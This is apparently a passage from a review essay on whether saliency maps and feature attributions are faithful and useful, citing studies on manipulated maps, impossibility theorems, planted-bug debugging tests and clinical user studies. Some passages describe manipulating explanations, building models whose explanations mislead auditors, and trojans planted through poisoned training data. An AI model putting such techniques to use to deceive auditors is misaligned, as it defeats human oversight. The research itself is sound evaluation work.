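For comparison, they also added random noise, raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness levels. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This matters more to ordinary users than the attacks do, because the noise was not designed to change the map. However, an appendix reports that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The scores of individual pixels therefore deserve less trust than a broad highlight.

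Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility to the number of pixels and the nonlinearity of the network. When the input moves by $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single nonlinear unit $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in each score is

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ pixels, so an image with 10,000 pixels is ten times as sensitive as one with 100 to a change that is just as hard to see. This fits the finding that small CIFAR-10 images were more robust than ImageNet photographs. With a single unit, all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor,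 so the map's pattern stays the same. A deeper network combines many units with different weights, so the pattern can change.

They argue that the network is fragile, not that the methods are broken, since a gradient map is correct both before and after the change.

### The part played by curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone who alters an image can choose its new saliency map almost freely. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat, and produced another map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods, including Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Integrated Gradients, on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the full set of class probabilities was around 0.001. Results were comparable for three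 other network designs.

A gradient-based saliency map can change even when the model's output does not. The inputs that get the same score from a network form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient can change direction abruptly where the surface bends sharply. For example, a ReLU network can compute $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore shifts all the attribution from the first feature to the second.

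For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the map can change:

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $d_g$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. The second inequality applies to networks that use softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, a smooth version of ReLU. The constant $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the formula doesn't limit how much its maps can change.

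The remedy, which follows from the formula, is to keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the map from a copy with softplus units, with $\beta$ around 1. In the example above, the gradients at the two points become nearly the same, about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, this method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy inputs and suitable noise. In their experiments, both kinds of smoothing made maps much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the defence. The softplus method needed one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needed 10 to 50.

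*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports a separate test on three image datasets, in which averaging over noise made maps more robust than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients on most measures. However, robustness against known attacks does not guarantee robustness against others. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) points out that the defences based on adversarial training lacked such a guarantee, and uses smoothing to provide one.

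One drawback of smoothing is that the map now describes a slightly different model. At (1, 0.99), a tiny change in $x_1$ changes the real output and a tiny change in $x_2$ does not, yet the smoothed map gives the two features almost equal scores. Those scores are more useful than the unsmoothed ones only if the user cares about changes much larger than 0.01.

People can also build models whose explanations mislead an auditor. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) both showed this.

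### What the impossibility theorem rules out

These results all concern particular images or networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a general limit on what a user can infer from a score. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

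The user in the theorem has the scores for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little, by up to $\delta$. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's estimate that she will repay. She needs a rule that turns the scores into an answer, perhaps with some randomness. Call its specificity (Spec) the chance that it correctly says "rises", taken for the rising model on which it does worst, and its sensitivity (Sens) the chance that it correctly says "falls", for the worst falling model. Then for every possible rule,

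$$\mathrm{Spec} \;\le\; 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

A rule that ignores the scores and predicts "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches this limit. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing. Their claim is about the worst case and does not mean that every SHAP value is random.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so that completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(z) = z$. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as $z$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly, passing through 1 at $z = 1$. Both models get a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's. If a user who sees the score guesses "falls" with probability $p$, the guess is right about B with probability $p$ and about A with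 probability $1 - p$, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. The argument extends to many features by using models that depend on only one of them, because linearity gives that feature the same score it would get alone.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like B, which behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of a reasonable size can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and all the common methods give the right answer for linear models.

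Much remains possible. A plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. For larger changes the user can simply run the model again with different values. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and she wants to detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ evaluations she never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with probability

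$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with how many features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations.

Later papers sometimes describe the theorem too broadly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the theorem proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

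### How far the results reach ordinary use

Defenders of attribution methods reply that many of these failures require an adversary or a model that nobody would train. This is a good reply to the attacks on images, because Dombrowski and colleagues do not show how often unaltered photographs produce misleading maps.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and argue that the usual fragility tests measure the weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. Two images may look alike to a person and still be very different to the network. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the score for the predicted class is also close:

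$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

They train a generator to produce such inputs for each image, and measure how much the attribution map changes on average. This is a fair correction to tests that add noise without checking whether the model's output changes. It doesn't answer Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept all the class probabilities nearly constant. An average can also miss the rare inputs an attacker would look for.

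*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposite view, and treats manipulable maps as a sign that the model's outputs do not determine the explanation. That is true of explanations for why the network gave an output, since two inputs with the same output can have completely different maps. But the gradient measures how sensitive the output is at one exact input, and that is fully determined. Ghorbani and colleagues are right that the gradient is correct at both inputs. The problem arises when a user wants to know why the network gave an output and takes the gradient as the answer.

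The complaint about rich model classes is weaker, because ordinary neural networks are rich enough. The theorem leaves open whether training tends to avoid models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues first studied this in very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the true slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time, which is poor but on average better than guessing.

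They then trained ten networks normally on each of eight standard datasets, and compared the scores with what happened when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, both at identifying which way to move a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, but the features there were single pixels, and few users ask what one pixel does. The tabular results are therefore stronger evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary practice. They concern only small changes to a feature, and don't show that SHAP fails at what it computes, which is how to divide the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the features.

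The choice of method can also change the map, even when the image and the model stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. But a user who tries several methods and keeps the map that looks most sensible has no safeguard against misleading herself.

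If two features are equal in all realistic data, even models as simple as $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ always agree on that data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows more generally that a model's behaviour on realistic data does not constrain its derivatives in directions away from that data at all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attribution can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups of features can avoid the failure.

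Caraker and colleagues proved that retraining can cause the problem without an adversary. If training runs differ in which of two features they rely on more, no ranking of features can be faithful to each trained model, stable across runs, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose one run of a credit model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. Any fixed ranking of the two is then unfaithful to one of the runs. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For one pair of correlated features in a breast cancer dataset, the order flipped between training runs 48% of the time. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces flips to below 1% but reports interchangeable features as tied.

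*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives a bound for methods that score features by hiding them and measuring how the output changes. It shows that a small change to the model can change these scores only a little. But retraining can change a model a lot, even when the new model is just as accurate.

Caraker and colleagues rightly say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, because a faithful method should produce different scores for two models that rely on different features. A bank can use the scores to describe the one model it has deployed, but it would be wrong to report from a single training run that income matters more than debt for whether people repay their loans.

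## Do saliency maps help people find faults in a model?

Usefulness needs its own tests, because an unfaithful saliency map can sometimes help a user and a faithful one can fail to. In most of these tests, researchers plant a fault in a model so that they know what it is, then check whether the maps show the fault and whether people notice it.

### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers: a misleading background in the training photographs, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and test images unlike the training data.

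For the first bug, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, but below 0.08 for the other two. Scores against a second, more lenient ideal ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but that ideal came partly from each method's own map of the empty background. One method scored 0.98 against the lenient ideal and 0.075 against the strict one. Most of the methods detected the background, though less clearly than the higher scores suggest.

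The maps did not help people find wrong labels. The team flipped 10% of the labels and compared the map for each mislabelled photograph with the map for the same photograph from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is unsurprising, since a dog is in the same part of the picture whatever its label is. Resetting the weights confirmed the earlier result that Guided Backpropagation and some versions of LRP barely respond to the higher layers.

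Judging the maps by eye could be misleading when the images were unfamiliar. For pictures of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on ImageNet (a similarity score of 0.57), but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was about zero.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants said that this model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended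 it. Participants rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

The maps may have caused the drop from 4 to 2, but every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. Most people can recognise a wrongly labelled dog, so participants may have judged the model by its predictions instead. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

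### Faults that nobody has mentioned

An engineer checking a real model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that seems to detect knee arthritis in X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a spurious signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

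To check that a network relied on the signal $c$, they added it to images that the network did not already assign to the affected class $j$, and measured how often the prediction $\hat{y}$ switched to that class:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[\,\hat{y}(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all of them. They then compared the networks' saliency maps, again using SSIM. The results for the tag include these:

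| Comparison | Gradient, hands | Guided Backprop., hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided Backprop., dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Faulty against normal network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

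When the tag was in the image and the network relied on it, the maps highlighted it. Guided Backpropagation did this best, although it had done poorly in the randomisation tests. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For dogs, the normal network's gradient maps were slightly more similar to the ideal map of the tag than the faulty network's were (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably highlighted the blurred background, and their similarity to the ideal map there was at most 0.35.

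If the tag is not in the image, a map can't highlight it, so the engineer could only notice something else odd about the map. By the paper's rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the gradient maps of faulty and normal hand networks differed on ordinary images. But she has no normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't show that the fault involved a tag.

A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, gave a similar result. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Without explanations, unwarned participants gave both the normal and the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps, they gave the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3, so the maps raised some doubt but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. Warned participants with SmoothGrad maps also gave the faulty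 model a median of 3. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as a hospital tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures. In their test on images of simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to an ideal map, almost as high as the 1.000 that perfect heatmaps scored. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images score close to zero, so the problem seems to depend on the images or the settings.

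Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human user with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. They taught the classifier to distinguish the heatmaps of 70 faulty networks from those of 70 normal ones, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 72% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On images of the affected class that did not contain the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. So the heatmaps contain traces of a fault even when the image lacks the signal that caused it, although people often can't see them. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples.

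### Trojans and the blank image

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 by tampering with its training data. A smiley-face patch, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They then applied 16 attribution methods to images containing such patches and checked whether the maps highlighted the patch. This is easier than real debugging, where a user might not have any images that contain the trigger.

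An early version of the benchmark measured the average difference between a map and the correct answer, which was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except Occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn) almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros.

The researchers warned that a map can inform a person even if its average error is no lower than a blank map's. The patch covers about 8% of the picture, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. Suppose a map gives the patch a score of 0.5 and everything else 0.1. A person would see the patch at once, but the average error is 0.13, which is worse than the blank map's. The researchers also noted that the blank map is not hard to beat, since a map with a single bright pixel on the patch and zeros elsewhere would have a lower error.

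The later version used the correlation between the map and the correct answer, which would give the map in this example a perfect score. By this measure, only six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average, five of them modestly. Occlusion was again the only method that beat it consistently. The new measure makes the blank-image result look less important, but Occlusion's success under both measures is more convincing. However, Occlusion is well suited to finding patches, and Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

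This part of the benchmark didn't involve human users. It shows that most attribution methods locate a patch poorly, but not how often a person would spot the patch from the map. The team did survey 1,000 people about a different kind of tool, which generates images that trigger a chosen answer. People picked the right trigger from eight options at most half the time with any of the nine tools, compared with 12.5% by chance.

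Casper and colleagues also question whether a user who already has images containing the trigger needs a map, since she could look at how the network handles those images. They cite a user study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped less than example images.

### Chest X-rays

In medicine, researchers have tested whether saliency maps highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own outlines to show how closely experts agree.

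Grad-CAM on a DenseNet was generally the best combination. In the 2022 preprint, its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (24.0% in the published article). Its hit rate, which measures how often its brightest point fell inside the reference outline, was 29.4% lower than theirs. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's was 76.2% lower, and the maps generally did badly on small or irregularly shaped findings. But for consolidation, where fluid or other matter fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

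These results don't show whether the maps were unfaithful. Saporta and colleagues explain that a map can miss the disease because the network relies on something else, which is the fault a user hopes to find, or because the map misrepresents a network that relies on the right thing. In the second case, a hospital might reject a good network because of a bad map. Either explanation would fit the results for medical devices visible in the X-ray. The network classified these almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the map's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

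Low resolution may explain part of the gap. When a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion. The averaging fault in Grad-CAM is probably not a cause, because it doesn't affect DenseNets.

The maps matched the reference somewhat better when the network was more confident (rank correlation 0.285). The researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use for confident positive predictions, but this restriction would not protect a user when the network is confident because it relies on a shortcut.

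### Accuracy, trust and preference among clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 23 of them published in 2025. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies. The review counted results separately for each outcome, including only studies that had measured it explicitly:

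| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference among explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The accuracy figures, which look almost as good as those for trust, overstate what explanations contribute. In one study that the review discusses among its positive results, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8 points added by the map were not statistically significant, so the benefit came from the prediction. In a real emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

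Trust is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a clinician should trust a wrong prediction less. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues describe, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In another, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. A study of 28 clinicians working on breast cancer found that more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no significant effect on trust. The two positive safety results came from designs meant to make clinicians reconsider, such as presenting contrasting arguments.

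The evidence is still weak. The review rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they had fewer than ten clinicians, and rated only eight as low risk. The counts also combine heatmaps with other kinds of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that attribution methods more often improve clinicians' perceptions, while the methods' effect on decisions is less clear. Most of these studies concern diagnosing patients, so they give only indirect evidence about finding faults in a model.

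### What the successes have in common

Saliency maps have revealed shortcuts that models rely on. Adebayo and colleagues list several examples, including DeGrave and colleagues' work on networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They note that people had often suspected or known about the spurious signal beforehand. They advise using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the map for the class that signal is supposed to indicate.

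A person also has to be able to see and name the signal. A saliency map can highlight a tag or a snowy background because each occupies a definite part of the image, but a blur or a wrong label does not show up as a bright region. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier was an easy case because its shortcut was the word "Posting", which anyone could read in the list of scores.

Choosing a method carefully can help when the fault is known. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did better than the original in faithfulness tests on a network with a planted spurious correlation. It also did better in the debugging test. This gives some support to choosing methods by testing them, although the result covers only one planted fault.

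Attribution scores have also helped people search for failures. Casper and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which people used scores for individual words to find small changes to a text that made a language model fail. Users could try each change and see at once whether it worked, so a misleading score did little harm.

A user who already suspects a specific fault can often test for it more directly without a saliency map. She can paste the hospital tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues first confirmed that their networks were faulty. This test also avoids the false alarms, because a network that doesn't use the tag will make the same predictions with or without it. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for suggesting faults than for confirming them.

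## Are the criticised methods still used, and did the critiques reduce their use?

People still use all the main methods that critics have tested. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomisation tests, seems to be used less than before. Grad-CAM, which passed them, has become the usual way to illustrate which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, especially in medicine. We don't know whether the critiques caused either change. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers that use Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, or of papers that cite the main critiques. The evidence is a few citation totals and several audits in which researchers read papers and recorded how each study was done.

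### What citation totals leave out

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists citation counts for the papers that introduced LIME (3,236), Grad-CAM (2,160), SHAP (1,212) and Integrated Gradients (696). By April 2026, an online index listed 20,561 citations for the Grad-CAM paper by Selvaraju and colleagues. The two Grad-CAM counts may come from different databases, so the nearly tenfold rise is only approximate.

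The whole field was growing over the same period. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers and found that a growing share came from outside computer science. In one specialty, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found one eligible paper from 2018 and 82 from 2025. If a fifth of these papers used Grad-CAM each year, the number using it would rise from almost none to about 16, even if nobody changed their opinion of the method.

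People also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the method in question. The 2021 survey credits partial dependence plots, which chart how a model's average output varies with one feature, with 10,353 citations. But those citations are to a 2001 paper best known for gradient boosting, a way of training models. Similarly, Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in a paper mainly about simplifying convolutional networks, so that paper's citation count doesn't measure how many people use the method.

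Citation counts also miss papers that use a method without citing the work that introduced it. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to one type of network. Seventeen cited only a software library for the method and 13 cited nothing for it, so a citation count would have missed about one use in six.

Citations of the critiques are just as hard to interpret. The chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues had 214 citations in Scopus by July 2026, about a hundredth of the Grad-CAM total. But it was published five years later and covers only one kind of image, so the comparison understates the attention it received.

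### Method by method

The closest evidence of a trend comes from brain imaging. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) ranks methods by their use in more than 300 papers, with the Grad-CAM family first, SHAP second, Guided Backpropagation sixth and LIME seventh. The survey reports that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation are losing attention because of their limitations.

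The remaining uses of Guided Backpropagation differ a lot. The survey describes a 2019 study by Tang and colleagues, who trained a network to classify the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. They presented Guided Grad-CAM maps as evidence that the network focused on the relevant features. Guided Grad-CAM had failed the sanity checks, but only months before the study appeared. Tang and colleagues also covered parts of each image and measured the effect, which gives their conclusion some independent support.

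Uzunova and colleagues tried Guided Backpropagation on retinal scans, found that its maps were noisy and did not distinguish between classes, and proposed their own method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) includes Guided Backpropagation in a benchmark of many methods, which is reasonable when a method's quality is disputed. A raw count would treat these two papers and the plaque study alike, although only the plaque study comes close to being a case of continued use despite criticism.

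LIME is usually criticised because repeated runs can give different scores for the same prediction. The neuroimaging survey criticises two studies, one on Parkinson's disease and one on cognitive decline, for using LIME without saying why they chose it. A third study applied both LIME and SHAP to brain tumours and did not validate either set of explanations. Lombardi and colleagues were more careful. They repeatedly trained a model to predict age from brain scans, using different subsets of the data, and compared the attribution scores. SHAP's scores were more consistent than LIME's, and the two methods' scores overlapped very little.

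The number of papers using SHAP says little about persistence, because the impossibility theorem rules out only some uses of its scores.

The growth in Grad-CAM's use also needs careful interpretation, because Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks and the averaging fault that Draelos and Carin found affects only some networks. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies and ResNets in 64. Grad-CAM doesn't have this fault when it is applied at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. The review doesn't report how many of the 31 studies drew their maps from a ResNet, so the number of affected maps is unknown.

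Low resolution is a more general limitation, and gets worse in three dimensions. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, give the example of a scan with 128 points along each side. After a typical network has halved the resolution four times, Grad-CAM has only 8 cells along each side. If the points are a millimetre apart, each cell covers 4.1 cubic centimetres, about eight times the volume of a lesion one centimetre across. Grad-CAM and its relatives still appeared in 21 of the 32 studies in the review. These methods are reasonable for showing which region of an organ mattered, but not for outlining a small lesion.

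### Grad-CAM on a different kind of network

The audit by Wall and colleagues concerns vision transformers, which date from late 2020, two years after the sanity checks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Every layer mixes information between the tokens. A standard model then makes its prediction from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch.

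Grad-CAM was designed for the grids of a convolutional network. A transformer has no exact equivalent, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one must choose which of its internal numbers to treat as the grid. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in each layer and two ways to weight them. In a standard 12-layer model, that already allows 144 different maps of the same image for the same class.

Some of these choices give useless maps. One common way to weight the $k$-th number in each token is to average the gradient of the class score over the patches:

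$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{ik}}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and token 1 is the extra one. After the last layer, the class score depends only on token 1, so every gradient in the sum is zero, all the weights are zero, and the map is blank. Wall and colleagues drew the alternatives for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. An author could pick the most convincing map, perhaps without meaning to mislead, and a reader told only that the paper "uses Grad-CAM" could not tell that they had done so.

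To see how papers justified their choice, Wall and colleagues recorded what each one cited:

| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or others written for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of the adaptation, or earlier transformer work that the paper says it followed | 26 | 15% |
| Earlier transformer work, without saying whether the paper followed it | 18 | 10% |
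| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Only 13 of the 175 papers described their own adaptation in enough detail for it to count as a distinct method. Another 13 papers said they followed one of these adaptations. Nine of the adaptations had no followers in the sample.

The audit measured what the papers reported and did not test whether the maps were faithful. Some of the 101 papers in the first row may be based on sensible choices that they don't describe. But Grad-CAM's good result in 2018 came from convolutional networks, so it is not evidence that any of the 144 maps is faithful.

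Wall and colleagues also recorded how each paper used its maps. In 135 papers (77%) the maps were only pictures, and the audit doesn't show how many of those papers drew a conclusion from them. Another 17 papers used the maps for quantitative analysis or evaluation. In the remaining 23, the map was part of a larger system, for example to suggest where an object's outline should go. Wall and colleagues worry about vague reporting in these papers in particular, because a different map could change the system's output. They are right that vague reporting makes the work hard to reproduce, but anyone can still check such a system by measuring whether its outlines are accurate.

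The papers came from the main computer vision conferences, the journal *IEEE Access* and NeurIPS, which had published the sanity checks. More appeared in 2024 than in any other year. Wall and colleagues suggest that some researchers may since have moved to methods designed for transformers, but they searched in April 2026, so the count for 2026 is incomplete.

### How often medical researchers test their maps

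Four reviews from 2026 state how many medical studies they examined. Three are mentioned above, and the fourth, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 studies of breast X-rays.

| Review | Studies | With an explanation method | Using Grad-CAM or a relative | With a quantitative test of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhati and colleagues, 3D scans | 32 | Nearly all, by selection | 21 | 4 |
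| Goodmaker and colleagues, mouth photographs | 127 | 47 | 31 | Not counted |
| Brak and colleagues, brain tumour scans | 213 | 40 | Among the most common | Not counted |
| Pesapane and colleagues, mammograms | 14 | All, by selection | Not counted | 9 |

Most of the papers on oral cancer and brain tumours didn't try to explain their models, so Grad-CAM was dominant only among the minority that did. Even those papers often reported little. Brak and colleagues list 15 of the 40 brain tumour studies as having explanations, but their table names no method for eight of them.

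Of the four 3D studies with a quantitative test, one checked whether the highlights overlapped with the right region, two altered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, and one checked whether the scores added up to the class score. None of these is a randomisation test. The other 28 studies relied mainly on looking at the maps or comparing them with known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation. Judging maps by eye was still normal practice in the 3D literature several years after "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warned against it.

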